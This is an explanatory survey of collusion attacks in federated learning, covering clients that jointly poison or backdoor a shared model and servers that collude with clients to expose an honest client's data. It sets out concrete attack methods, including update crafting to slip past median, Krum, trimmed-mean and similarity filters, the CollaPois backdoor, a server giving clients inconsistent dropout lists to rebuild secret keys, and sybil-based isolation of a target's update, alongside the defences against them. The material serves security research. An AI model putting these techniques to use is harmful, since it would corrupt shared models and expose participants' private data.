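# Collusion attacks in federated learning: colluding clients and servers that collude with clients

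## Who can collude in federated learning, and what do they gain?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the current model to a set of clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only an update, meaning a gradient or a set of changed model weights, and the server combines these updates into the next model. In a collusion attack, several participants act for one adversary while the system treats them as independent. They may want to damage or steer the shared model, or to learn the private data of a participant outside their group. Most defences work only while the colluding group stays below some size, and some also require that the server not collude.

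### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a training round in five steps. First, the server samples n clients from the client population N; a phone may be eligible only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients then download the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its local data to compute an update. The server collects the updates, sometimes dropping slow clients once enough have reported, and combines them, usually by averaging. Finally, it applies the combined update to the shared model.

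Federated learning on phones typically involves a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. When the clients are organisations (the "cross-silo" setting), there are typically 2 to 100 of them, and most take part in every round. A single phone may therefore get one chance to interfere, or none, whereas an organisation such as a hospital can interfere throughout training. A large group of colluding phones partly makes up for this, because some member may be present in each round.

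Without further protection, the server sees every update in every round, while a client sees only the models it receives in the rounds it joins. A client can still learn something about the other clients, because the difference between two successive models reflects the combined update.

An update can reveal training data because the client computes it from that data. If a layer computes z = Wx + b and is trained on a single example x, each row of the gradient for W equals x multiplied by the matching entry of the gradient for b. Anyone who has both gradients can therefore recover x by dividing a row by its matching entry, as long as that entry is not zero. With more examples and deeper networks, an attacker can use gradient inversion, which starts from random inputs and adjusts them until their gradient matches the observed one. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez,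 Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, reports that in practice large batches and several local training steps blur the reconstruction, and that the search often gets stuck in local minima.

The same openness lets a client change the model. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, show that if the server takes a plain average of n updates, a malicious client can make the result any vector T by sending nT minus the sum of the other updates. The client does not normally know that sum, but updates change little from round to round near the end of training, so the previous round's sum is a fair estimate. Alipour and Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, develop this into a systematic attack by what they call a dictator client. This client works out the previous round's total from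 the change in the model, subtracts its own part, and cancels the rest in its next upload. The final model is then what the dictator would have trained alone, apart from the other clients' contributions in the last round.

One attacker is enough to defeat plain summing or averaging. Collusion becomes important when the system has a better defence, and two kinds of defence matter most.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule, such as a coordinate-wise median, that limits the effect of a bounded number of arbitrary updates. Such rules usually require that the c colluders be a minority of the n participants. *FedNIA* (2025), which proposes a filter for poisoned updates, states that it relies on a benign majority, which no longer exists once c reaches n/2.

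Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update. Many versions split each client's masking secret into shares, and any t shares can rebuild it, so privacy depends on how many of the parties holding shares collude. Secure aggregation is awkward to combine with robust aggregation rules because those rules generally compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

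### What counts as collusion

Alipour and Amiri describe collusion attacks as malicious clients coordinating to strengthen an attack or to get past defences designed for independent attackers. A server can also take part, so this report defines collusion more broadly, as parties under one adversary pooling what they know or agreeing on what they send.

For clients, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, offer a formal test. Let Pᵢ be what compromised client i knows before the round, such as its code, its data and the models it has already seen, and let Kᵢ be everything it knows when it produces its malicious update. Clients i and j are non-collusive if

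(Kᵢ − Pᵢ) ∩ (Kⱼ − Pⱼ) = ∅,

that is, if they share no private information gained during the attack. If the overlap is not empty, they collude. The newly broadcast model has to count as public here, or every pair of clients in the round would fail.

The dictator attack can be carried out with or without collusion. A lone dictator uses only its own gradients and the models it receives. In the group version, c clients divide the work of cancelling everyone else's contributions and exchange their gradients each round to maintain a common local model. This is collusion because their new knowledge overlaps.

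Attackers who only agree in advance do not meet the test for collusion. If malware carries the same code and the same aim to many phones, those phones are non-collusive attackers as long as they do not communicate afterwards. Mouri and colleagues base their own attack on this scenario. Under the wider definition, it could count as collusion by prior agreement. The distinction matters little for robust aggregation, where the limit is on the number of bad updates regardless of how their senders came to agree, but it matters a great deal for secure aggregation, because clients that never communicate cannot pool their secret shares.

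Avent and colleagues also distinguish collusion among current participants from collusion across rounds, in which past participants help future ones attack a later update.

An adversary can take over real devices, which have genuine data and identities, or create sybil clients, which are fake clients that it runs itself. Mouri and colleagues doubt that taking over real devices can support collusion on a large scale. Citing earlier work, they say a successful poisoning attack needs about 20% of all clients, which means 200,000 devices in a system of one million. The adversary would have to keep those devices in contact through a command server, which firewalls may detect and whose loss could end the attack. Mouri and colleagues extend the argument to hospitals and companies, whose networks are hard to breach. That extension applies only to outsiders who must break in, not to organisations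 that choose to collude.

Sybils avoid the coordination problem because one attacker controls them all and has all their information. Emulators and virtual machines make them fairly easy to create, though a system that verifies its clients may detect them. A few sybils can be enough where defences are weak. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite an experiment by Fung and colleagues on handwritten digits in which two sybils caused the final model to classify 96.2% of 1s as 7s.

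### Four cases

Researchers also classify adversaries by whether they follow the protocol. An honest-but-curious party follows it but tries to learn private data from what it sees. A malicious party may also break the protocol, for instance by sending false messages. Colluders who only want information can often remain honest-but-curious, because they can share what they see with each other outside the protocol and send honest participants nothing that looks wrong. Clients who poison a model with crafted updates are malicious by definition.

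| Who colludes, and for what | Goal | Knowledge | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, to poison | Lower the model's accuracy, or plant a chosen behaviour | The broadcast models; the data and honest updates of all c colluders | Choose c of the n updates jointly |
| Clients, to infer | Learn about a peer's training data | The broadcast models; the colluders' own updates and any secret shares they hold | Pool information; if malicious, also send crafted messages |
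| Server and clients, to infer | Isolate an honest client's update | All messages to the server; the colluders' updates, keys and shares | Pool information; if malicious, also choose participants and add sybils |
| Server and clients, to poison | Install a chosen model without honest clients noticing | As in the row above | Alter the model directly; feed in forged updates through the colluders |

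*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) makes the usual distinction between two goals in the first row. Untargeted attacks degrade the whole model or stop it from converging, and targeted attacks make it misclassify particular inputs.

Clients who want a peer's data have less information than the server, because they never receive the peer's update. With plain averaging, however, they can compute the sum of all n updates from two successive shared models if they know the server's learning rate. If c clients collude, they can subtract their own updates to get the sum of the other n − c. When c = n − 1, that sum is the victim's update. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also describe attacks that a client can attempt alone, by training a generator, with the shared model as the discriminator, to produce samples that resemble other clients' data.

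In an unprotected system, the server does not need accomplices for inference because it already sees each client's update. Colluding clients help the server when secure aggregation is used, because it can subtract their updates from the sum. It may also obtain secrets from them that the protocol was meant to spread among independent parties.

A server seems to have little need for colluding clients to poison a model. Avent and colleagues observe that an adversary who compromises the aggregator can easily carry out both targeted and untargeted attacks. They set the case aside because proofs of honest training seem to raise similar problems in federated and ordinary distributed learning. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues assume an honest or honest-but-curious server when they discuss poisoning, reasoning that a rational model manager has no interest in damaging its own model. This argument is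 reasonable for sabotage but less convincing for a backdoor, which a manager might well want in a model that other organisations will use.

Colluding clients can help a server manipulate the model when honest clients check its work. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022) surveys schemes in which the server must return a proof with the new model, and can obtain a valid proof only by aggregating correctly. But the proof does not show that the inputs are honest, so if accomplices submit forged updates, the server can aggregate them correctly and still get the model it wants. According to *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026), verification becomes infeasible when a server and some users forge the model together, because the users can present forged results as legitimate updates. The verification extension in *λ-SecAgg* (2023) also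 requires that the server and the users not collude. Beyond such exclusions, the literature has little on the fourth case.

### Where threat models draw the line

Avent and colleagues list collusion among the basic capabilities of a poisoning adversary, along with how often it can take part and whether it can adapt during training. For privacy, they give the example of an adversary who observes everything on the server without influencing it, and who also controls up to a fixed fraction of the clients and can change their behaviour at will. This combines an honest-but-curious server with malicious clients. A privacy guarantee proved for that fraction may weaken if the adversary controls more clients.

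A limit on the fraction of compromised clients is hard to guarantee when the server is the adversary. Clients on phones can communicate only through the server, so they depend on it to set up private channels and choose participants fairly. A malicious server could invent many clients or favor devices it knows are compromised. Suppose that 1% of N = 1,000,000 phones are compromised. A random round of n = 1,000 would contain about 10 of them. But a server that knows which 10,000 phones are compromised can fill a round with 999 of them and one honest phone. A low rate of compromise therefore protects honest clients only if the adversary doesn't control selection.

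The survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues instead sorts security attacks by target, training phase, intent, execution style and whether the attacker is an insider or an outsider, and it sorts privacy attacks by a similar list. Neither list includes whether attackers coordinate, although the survey discusses sybils and notes that insiders may work with outsiders. It concludes that most current solutions assume honest or uniformly distributed clients, which leaves a gap in defending against collusion. The older scheme is more useful here because whether a guarantee applies depends on the number of colluders and the role of the server.

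Protocols differ in which parties they assume can collude. *No Vandalism* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines secure aggregation with a filter against poisoning. It assumes that the server is honest-but-curious and colludes with no client. Up to t − 1 clients may collude, where t is the number needed to rebuild a shared secret. These clients may be fully malicious, so they can poison the model, send inconsistent messages or refuse to send any.

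In *An Efficient and Multi-Private Key Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier encryption schemes in which all clients share one key pair, because a single compromised client breaks the system. In their scheme, the server can collude with up to N − 2 of the N clients, who hand over their private values, and the group still learns only the sum of the other two updates. No protocol that reveals the exact sum can do better, because N − 1 colluders could find the last update by subtraction. The scheme also tolerates N − 2 clients dropping out, but it cannot tolerate the maximum of both at once. If only two clients remain online and one of them colludes with the server, the other's update is exposed.

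Tolerating more colluders does not make Yang and colleagues' scheme safer in general, because it assumes that the server and all clients follow the protocol. Its N − 2 colluders may share secrets but not send false messages, whereas the clients in *No Vandalism* may do both. Neither model covers a server that fills a round with sybils.

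## How do colluding clients poison a model, and why must their number be bounded?

### Why no rule survives a coordinated half

Suppose that half of the clients in a round are honest and the other half collude. The colluders agree on a false dataset, train on it exactly as the protocol prescribes, and send the results. Now suppose instead that the second group's data is real and the first group's is false. The server receives the same updates from the same clients in both cases, so a rule that uses only the updates must produce the same model. If the two groups' data lead to clearly different models, that result is wrong in at least one case. A randomised rule must still fail at least half the time in one of the two cases. *LiD-FL*, by Liu, Shan and colleagues, cites several earlier proofs that robust aggregation breaks down once honest clients are fewer than half.

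When fewer than half of the clients collude, an aggregation rule can rely on the honest majority, but the colluders still have some influence. For example, if six honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for a single model parameter, the median is 1.0. If three colluders then all send 0.7, the median of the nine values falls to 0.8, although none of the nine is an outlier. Sending −5 would have had the same effect, because a median depends on how many values lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. The colluders can therefore send plausible values without weakening their attack. With up to five colluders, the median stays between 0.7 and 1.3 whatever they send, but seven colluders would be a majority of the thirteen clients and could make the median −5 by all sending −5.

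Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole updates. It scores each update by summing the distances to its n − c − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server adopts the update with the lowest score. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates. Krum requires that n exceed 2c + 2. Without a bound of this kind, colluders could defeat it by submitting identical updates. Each malicious update would then have c − 1 copies at distance zero. If n is 2c + 1 or less, these copies fill all its neighbour places, so its score is zero and Krum can select it however far it lies from the honest updates.

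When Krum's condition holds, a colluder's score must include at least two honest neighbours, but colluders still benefit from submitting identical updates. With n = 10 and c = 3, Krum counts five neighbours. An honest update's score is typically the sum of five distances to other honest updates, while a colluder's is the sum of two zeros and three distances to honest updates. The colluder's update can therefore be farther from the honest updates than they are from each other and still get the lowest score.

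These limits apply to each round separately, so bounding the malicious share of the whole population is not enough. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, at least five of the ten are malicious in about 3.3% of rounds. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is about 96%. Krum's condition allows only three colluders among ten clients, so it fails in about 12% of rounds. With 100 clients per round, the chance of a malicious majority is below one in a billion, but a server that sets c to the expected 20 will still have set it too low in about 44% of rounds.

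### Hiding inside the honest spread

Honest updates differ because clients have different data and train on random batches of it. Colluders can pool their own honest updates to estimate how large these differences are, then all send the same shifted update just inside the normal range. A client acting alone has only one update, so it can't estimate the spread this way.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) developed the idea in *A Little Is Enough*. In the account by Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, every colluder sends the honest mean minus z standard deviations, parameter by parameter. To choose z, the attacker works out how many honest "supporters" the colluders need for a majority, which is

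s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − c.

It then chooses the largest z at which about s honest clients are still expected to lie farther from the mean than the colluders. Assuming a normal distribution, this is the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − c − s)/(n − c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With n = 50 and c = 10, the attacker needs 16 supporters among the 40 honest clients, which gives z ≈ 0.25. With c = 20, it needs only 6 of 30, and z rises to about 0.84. Doubling the number of colluders more than triples the shift, even though they still make up less than half of the clients. The shift is small in any one round, but the colluders repeat it in the same direction, so the error accumulates. Özfatura and colleagues point out that such attacks can make larger shifts when honest updates vary more. Clients can limit the shift by sending a running average of their gradients (momentum), though Özfatura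 and colleagues also designed an attack that defeats a leading momentum-based defence.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020) tailored attacks to specific aggregation rules. Against Krum, according to Mouri and colleagues, the attacker searches for a harmful update that Krum will select and places the other c − 1 updates close to it. This exploits the scoring weakness. Against the trimmed mean, which drops the c highest and c lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, the colluders send values three to four standard deviations from their own mean. The server drops these values but also drops c honest values from the other end, so the average of the remaining values moves towards the colluders.

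Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) designed attacks that don't require knowing the server's aggregation rule. In their Min-Max attack, the colluders add a harmful vector to the mean of the honest updates. They make this vector as long as possible while keeping the malicious update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*). Min-Sum instead limits the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to the honest ones to the largest such sum for any honest update.

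Newer rules such as FLAME and MDAM also need the number of colluders to stay below n/2, but this bound does not make them safe. FLAME shortens any update longer than the median length, groups updates by the angles between them, and averages only a group containing more than half the clients. MDAM averages the n − c updates with the smallest maximum distance between them. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that broke both rules with fewer than n/2 colluders. Against FLAME, the colluders shorten their malicious updates and rotate them towards an honest one. Against MDAM, the c colluders send identical updates that fit within the spread of the honest ones, so the rule can keep all the malicious updates and discard c honest ones.

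### Sharing a backdoor

Colluders can divide the work of planting a backdoor or share its result. In the distributed backdoor attack of Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), each colluder trains on one fragment of a trigger pattern, and an attacker later activates the backdoor with the whole pattern.

CollaPois, which Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, designed, relies on a shared result. The attacker pools the compromised clients' data, adds copies that contain a trigger and carry the attacker's chosen label, and trains a backdoored model X. In every round t in which the server selects it, a colluder sends

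ψ(X − θₜ),

where θₜ is the current shared model and ψ is a random number, for example between 0.9 and 1. Honest clients with different data pull the model in different directions and partly cancel out, while the colluders always pull towards X.

Lai and colleagues also derive the smallest share of compromised clients that can move the model towards X in a round. If the angles between the honest updates and the malicious direction have mean μ and standard deviation σ in radians, and ψ ranges from a to b, that share is

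(2 − σ² − μ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²).

Wider angles reduce the required share of colluders, which fits the idea that scattered honest updates are weaker. But the derivation replaces the cosine of each angle β with 1 − β²/2, which reaches zero at about 81°, where the true cosine is 0.16. If every angle were 81° and ψ averaged 0.95, the formula would require no colluders, while the condition it approximates would require about 14%. The experiments are better evidence of how few colluders the attack needs.

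Lai and colleagues tested the attack on a Twitter sentiment dataset with 5,600 clients and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters with 3,400 clients. The server selected 1% of clients per round. With 1% of clients compromised, the backdoor worked in about 80 to 83% of attempts on average, and it worked most often when clients' data differed most. Two defences that clip updates and add noise left success rates as high as 89.02% and 91.60%. Krum and a rule that adapts the learning rate did more to stop the attack, but they reduced accuracy on clean data by an average of 24.93% and 61.53%.

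When 0.5% of the sentiment clients (28) were compromised, the backdoor's average success rate was 86.12% among the most affected quarter of honest clients. Lai and colleagues choose that quarter partly by how well the backdoor works on them, so the figure describes the worst-hit clients, not typical ones. Clients whose labels resembled the colluders' were at greater risk. On FEMNIST, the backdoor's success rate was 98.49% for the most affected 1% and 31.60% for the least affected half.

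These results are consistent with the one-half limit, which concerns what a rule can guarantee, but they show that a tiny group can succeed without ever approaching a majority. When 1% of clients collude on FEMNIST, there are 34 colluders on average and each round also averages 34 clients, so roughly 71% of rounds include no colluder. The attack works because the colluders' efforts add up over many rounds.

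### Do attackers need to coordinate?

Mouri and colleagues argue that a botnet large enough to poison a model is impractical, but an attacker can use fake (sybil) clients instead, as in Cao and Gong's MPAF (2022). The attacker picks an inaccurate model, and each fake client sends a multiple of the difference between that model and the current global one. CollaPois pulls the global model in a similar way, but towards a backdoored model. PoisonedFL, a later fake-client attack, also keeps its direction consistent across rounds, since attacks coordinated only within each round partly cancel out over time. An attacker would still need 250,000 fake clients to make up 20% of all clients in a system with a million real ones.

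The botnet argument is weaker against CollaPois. One percent of a million clients is 10,000, but they don't need to communicate again once they have X. Clients who received X before the round would not count as collusive under Mouri and colleagues' formal test.

Mouri and colleagues' own attack, XFED, does without communication altogether. Each attacker trains normally to obtain an honest update u, and then sends

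u − k·u/‖u‖.

This shortens u, or reverses it once k exceeds the length of u. The attacker chooses k based on how the shared model changed in past rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. The length of the resulting vector is k. The attacker uses the shared model's changes in place of the spread that colluders would measure by pooling their updates.

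Mouri and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to compare XFED with coordinated attacks. Of the 100 clients, 20 were malicious. The table shows the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the last tenth of training.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack (%) | XFED | Min-Max | Fang | A Little Is Enough | MPAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.02 | 81.43 | 17.70 | 85.22 | 4.98 | 84.92 |
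| Median | 94.61 | 12.21 | 11.43 | 14.31 | 8.00 | 5.15 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.69 | 15.19 | 13.64 | 21.27 | 6.91 | 5.55 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.57 | 12.50 | 9.08 | 11.91 | 7.68 | 5.58 |
| FLAME | 93.33 | 79.24 | 34.07 | not tested | 11.34 | 3.44 |

Attackers can do serious damage without communicating. Against the FLAME defense, XFED, in which attackers don't communicate, reduces accuracy more than twice as much as the coordinated Min-Max attack. Coordinated attacks still do more damage in some cases where the attacker can tailor the attack to a known aggregation rule, as with Fang's attack on the trimmed mean.

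These results don't show that coordination is worthless, because the attacks also differ in the direction and size of their changes. Both choices matter greatly within XFED. If the attacker sets k to the median change without adding the deviation, the loss under FLAME falls from 79.24 to 34.21 points, almost the same as for Min-Max. If it keeps the usual k but uses only the sign of each parameter to set the direction, the loss is 3.38 points. A fair test would run the same attack with and without shared information, which Mouri and colleagues did not do. XFED's attackers are also somewhat coordinated without sharing information, since they run the same code and see the same sequence of models.

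Random selection of clients may also matter. Under XFED, Multi-Krum lost 17.48 points on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, when all 100 clients took part in every round, and 40.22 points when the server drew 100 clients at random from 10,000. Mouri and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the number of attackers changing from round to round.

### Looking for clients that are too similar

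Coordinated attackers often send nearly identical updates, whereas honest clients with different data rarely do. FoolsGold, a defence by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, compares the directions of clients' updates across rounds and gives less weight to clients that resemble each other. In the MNIST experiment it limited the loss from Min-Max to 3.56 points, but XFED's attackers, which act independently, still caused a loss of 36.11 points. FoolsGold can also fail against coordinated attackers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, MPAF's fake clients caused a loss of 52.18 points.

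Penalising similarity conflicts with rules such as Krum, which treat agreement as a sign of honesty. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that simply combining the two approaches will reject honest clients in one situation or the other. In their defence, the server instead rejects any client whose update has a cosine similarity above a fixed threshold of 0.8 with that of any other selected client. A separate filter then checks the remaining clients for outliers. The defence also favours clients with a good record and uses a neural network to clean up suspicious updates.

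Wan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, using the A Little Is Enough attack. Their defence kept accuracy at 71.61% with 48% attackers, compared with 75.51% for undefended training without an attack. Under median aggregation, accuracy fell to 50.47% with 30% attackers and to 10%, no better than guessing, with 40%. Removing the similarity filter from their defence lowered accuracy with 30% attackers from 73.43% to 68.58%, so the filter accounted for only part of the defence's robustness.

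Colluders can evade a fixed similarity threshold by each adding its own random noise to a shared malicious vector. In a large model, separate noise vectors are almost at right angles to one another and to the shared vector, so if the noise is r times as long as the shared vector, the cosine similarity between two colluders is about 1/(1 + r²). Noise just over half as long as the shared vector brings the similarity below 0.8. The noise makes each update about 12% longer, which another filter might catch, but it largely cancels when the server averages many colluders' updates. CollaPois's random factor ψ does not lower the similarity, because it changes only the length of an update, so two colluders in the same round would have a similarity of exactly 1. However, in the FEMNIST setting with 1% of clients compromised, only about 5% of rounds contain two or more colluders.

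Yue and colleagues describe further ways to evade detection. Attackers can split into groups that use different methods, change methods between rounds, or send decoy models to mislead the server. However, splitting up loses some of the mutual support that makes collusion effective. When Wan and colleagues had half the attackers use A Little Is Enough and the other half train on false labels, accuracy under median aggregation was 64.82%, compared with 50.47% when all of them used A Little Is Enough.

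### Surviving a malicious majority

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence weakens when attackers are in the majority, because the server must still assume that most clients are reliable. To do better, a scheme must avoid the symmetry argument, either by using information besides the updates or by not committing to a single model.

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives the server a small clean dataset. In each round, the server computes its own update from this data and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction, so colluders can no longer succeed through numbers alone. In Mouri and colleagues' MNIST experiment, where the server had 100 clean examples, FLTrust limited XFED's damage to 7.35 points.

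The server's clean data must be representative of the clients' data. When Mouri and colleagues drew 90% of the server's examples from one class of Purchase-100, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.91% with balanced data to 60.22%, and the damage from XFED rose from 8.83 to 17.11 points. FLTrust also did worse in Wan and colleagues' experiments, where clients had quite different data. It reached only 56.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30% attackers. Both groups also object that a server in federated learning should not hold such data at all, although this is less of a problem where suitable public data exists.

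LiD-FL, the scheme by Liu and colleagues, keeps a list of q models and guarantees only that at least one is good. In each round, the server picks a model from the list and a client at random, and adds that client's updated version to the list. Each client then votes for a model, and honest clients choose the one that performs best on their own data. The server drops the model with the fewest votes. If γ is the honest share of clients, the list must hold at least ⌊1/γ⌋ models. The added model brings the number of candidates above 1/γ, so a model that all honest clients support cannot come last. With 30% honest clients, three models are enough. At the end, each client chooses the model that does best on its own data.

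This works without trusted data on the server only because honest clients can use their own data to recognise a good model. Liu and colleagues assume that all clients' data comes from the same distribution, so that honest clients tend to agree. They prove convergence only for strongly convex losses, which excludes neural networks. The server must also know a lower bound on γ. An attacker who can keep adding sybil clients can push the honest share below any such bound, and the guarantee then fails.

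## How can a server and its clients expose an honest client's data?

Secure aggregation is meant to hide each client's update with random masks, even from the server. If enough clients collude with the server, it can remove the masks from an honest client's update. Even if it cannot remove them, it may be able to infer the update from the sum of the clients' updates, which the protocol lets it learn.

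### How the masks work

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol designed for phones that several later schemes build on. Every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 9. The first and second agree on a mask of 40, the first and third on 13, and the second and third on 22. They send 5 + 40 + 13 = 58, 7 − 40 + 22 = −11 and 9 − 13 − 22 = −26. Each number reveals little by itself, but together they add up to 21, the true total. In the real protocol, all arithmetic is modulo a large number R, which makes each masked value look completely random.

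A mask must be as long as the update, which can have millions of entries, so the clients exchange short keys instead of full masks. Each client keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Any two clients can then compute the same seed, each from its own secret key and the other's public key. A pseudorandom generator expands this seed into a full mask.

If a client drops out after the others have applied the masks they share with it, those masks no longer cancel. Each client therefore gives every participant a share of its secret key beforehand. Fewer than t shares reveal nothing about the key. When a client drops out, the server collects t shares, rebuilds the key and recomputes the missing masks.

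This repair creates a new danger, because the missing client may only be slow. If its masked update arrives after the server has rebuilt its key, the server can remove the masks and read the update. A dishonest server could do the same by falsely claiming that the client had dropped out. Each client u therefore adds a second mask, which it generates from a private seed bᵤ, and splits that seed into shares as well. It sends

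yᵤ = xᵤ + PRG(bᵤ) + Σ PRG(sᵤᵥ) over v > u − Σ PRG(sᵤᵥ) over v < u (mod R),

where xᵤ is the update, sᵤᵥ is the seed that u has in common with client v, and PRG is the generator. At the end of the round, the server may ask for shares of bᵤ if u's update arrived, or for shares of u's secret key if it did not. An honest client never reveals both for the same u.

### Telling two stories about one client

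Colluders can ignore that last rule. Each of the c colluders holds a share of both secrets and can hand over both, so the server needs only t − c further shares of each. No honest client will supply one of each kind, but Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Lotto*, describe how the server can get them from different clients. It tells one group of honest clients that the target has dropped out, and another group that it has not. The n − c honest clients include the target, which will release its own share of bᵤ because it knows that it is still online. Two groups of the required size therefore exist when

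2(t − c) ≤ n − c, or c ≥ 2t − n.

With n = 100 clients and a threshold of t = 67 shares, the server needs at least 34 colluding clients. It splits the 66 honest clients into two groups of 33. Each group's 33 shares and the colluders' 34 make 67, so the server can rebuild both secrets and unmask the target's update. With 33 colluders, the two groups would need 34 honest clients each, or 68 in total, but there are only 67.

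The attack becomes possible as soon as the number of colluding clients, c, is too large for the privacy proof to hold. Bonawitz and colleagues prove privacy against a server that breaks the protocol if c < 2t − n. For a server that colludes with clients, they set t to at least ⌊2n/3⌋ + 1. When n = 100, the minimum t is 67, which allows up to 33 colluders.

The 2017 protocol also checks whether the server has sent different clients different lists of surviving clients. Each client signs the list it received and releases its shares only after seeing t valid signatures on that same list. With 34 colluders, this check fails too, because they sign both versions of the list. Together with 33 honest signatures, that gives each version the required 67.

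The check does help when there are fewer colluders. Suppose that n = 100, t = 60, nobody colludes and the protocol has no check. The server could tell every client that 40 others had dropped out, and vary the 40 from client to client. It would collect 4,000 key shares, enough to rebuild 66 secret keys, and could then work out the sum of the remaining 34 updates. With the check, it cannot gather 60 signatures on each of two different lists, so any sum it learns covers at least 60 clients. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version that describes no such check, sets the threshold at 2n/3 for a server that lies about dropouts without help, and at 4n/5 for one that can also read some clients' memory.

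A server that follows the protocol gives every client the same account of who dropped out, so it needs t colluders, who can then rebuild both secrets from their own shares. In the example, it needs 67 colluders instead of 34. The gap is much wider when t is low. With t = 51, a server acting alone cannot unmask anyone, but a lying server needs only two colluders, while an honest-but-curious one needs 51. Raising t by one lets the protocol withstand two more colluders when the server lies, but one fewer dropout, because t clients must stay until the end.

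All these counts assume that the target gave its shares to the other clients, not to the server posing as them. Messages between phones pass through the server, so without a safeguard it could impersonate every other participant and collect all the shares. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require either a register of clients' signing keys or a server that honestly passes on the first keys. A register stops the server from impersonating existing clients, but not from registering sybil clients of its own.

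### When the sum gives the client away

Even if every mask and share stays secret, the colluders can subtract their own updates from the sum. If n − 1 of the n clients collude, this leaves only the victim's update.

Better cryptography cannot prevent this. Even if a completely trustworthy person collected the updates in private and announced only their total, the colluders could do the same subtraction. Any protocol that outputs the exact sum gives them at least as much information. In *DHSA*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) therefore aim for privacy against at most n − 2 colluders, the same limit as in Yang, Liu and colleagues' scheme.

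In a round of 100 clients, subtraction requires 99 colluders, while the two-stories attack requires 34. But subtraction works against every protocol with an exact sum, and the server never has to lie about a dropout. Nguyen, Thai and colleagues point out in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) that the server only has to select one victim and fill the rest of the round with colluders. The server cannot select the victim alone, because some protocols require the selected clients to communicate with one another.

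### One target among sybils

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) tested this attack on a system that also used distributed differential privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise to an output so that nobody can confidently tell whether it depended on a particular person's data. In the distributed version, each client adds a small share of the noise, and only the combined noise is enough to protect the data.

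In the attack, the server selects one target and fills the other places with sybils. It alters the model's weights so that many neurons in the first layer respond to only a few of the target's data points, then sends out the model. The target trains honestly and adds its share of noise. The sybils add no noise and return zeros or other values that the server knows, so the server can isolate the target's update from the sum, with only the target's own noise added. Where a neuron has responded to a single data point, the server can estimate that point by dividing gradients, the same method that recovers a single example from an unprotected update.

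Boenisch and colleagues also ran experiments in which some of the other participants were honest, with 50 participants per round and 20 data points per participant.

| Honest clients, including the target | Sybils | Target's points that the server could reconstruct individually (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 86.7 |
| 5 | 45 | 63.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 20 | 30 | 25.0 |
| 30 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 |

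The paper's text gives 95% for the first row, but its table gives 86.7%. With either figure, the target loses most of its protection well before it is the only honest client. With nine other honest clients, the server could still separate out two-fifths of the target's points, although it could not tell from the sum which of the ten clients a point came from.

"Individually" here means only that a point does not overlap with others. The average signal-to-noise ratio was just 0.015 when the target was alone, so noise obscured most of the raw reconstructions. The server can improve them because the altered weights make the same point appear many times, in some cases in about 70 of 1,000 neurons. Boenisch and colleagues discarded the noisiest copies, grouped similar ones and averaged each group, which made the CIFAR-10 images clearer. For film reviews, they matched each noisy word to the nearest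 real one and often recovered the original sentence. This worked less well when the model already classified a review correctly, because the gradient was then close to zero.

They also found a weakness in how clients limit their updates. Before adding noise, a client scales down any layer's gradient that exceeds a set length. Because this limit applies to the whole layer rather than to each neuron, a server can alter the model so that a few neurons receive nearly all of the gradient. The layer stays within the limit, but the data points behind those neurons stand out from the noise.

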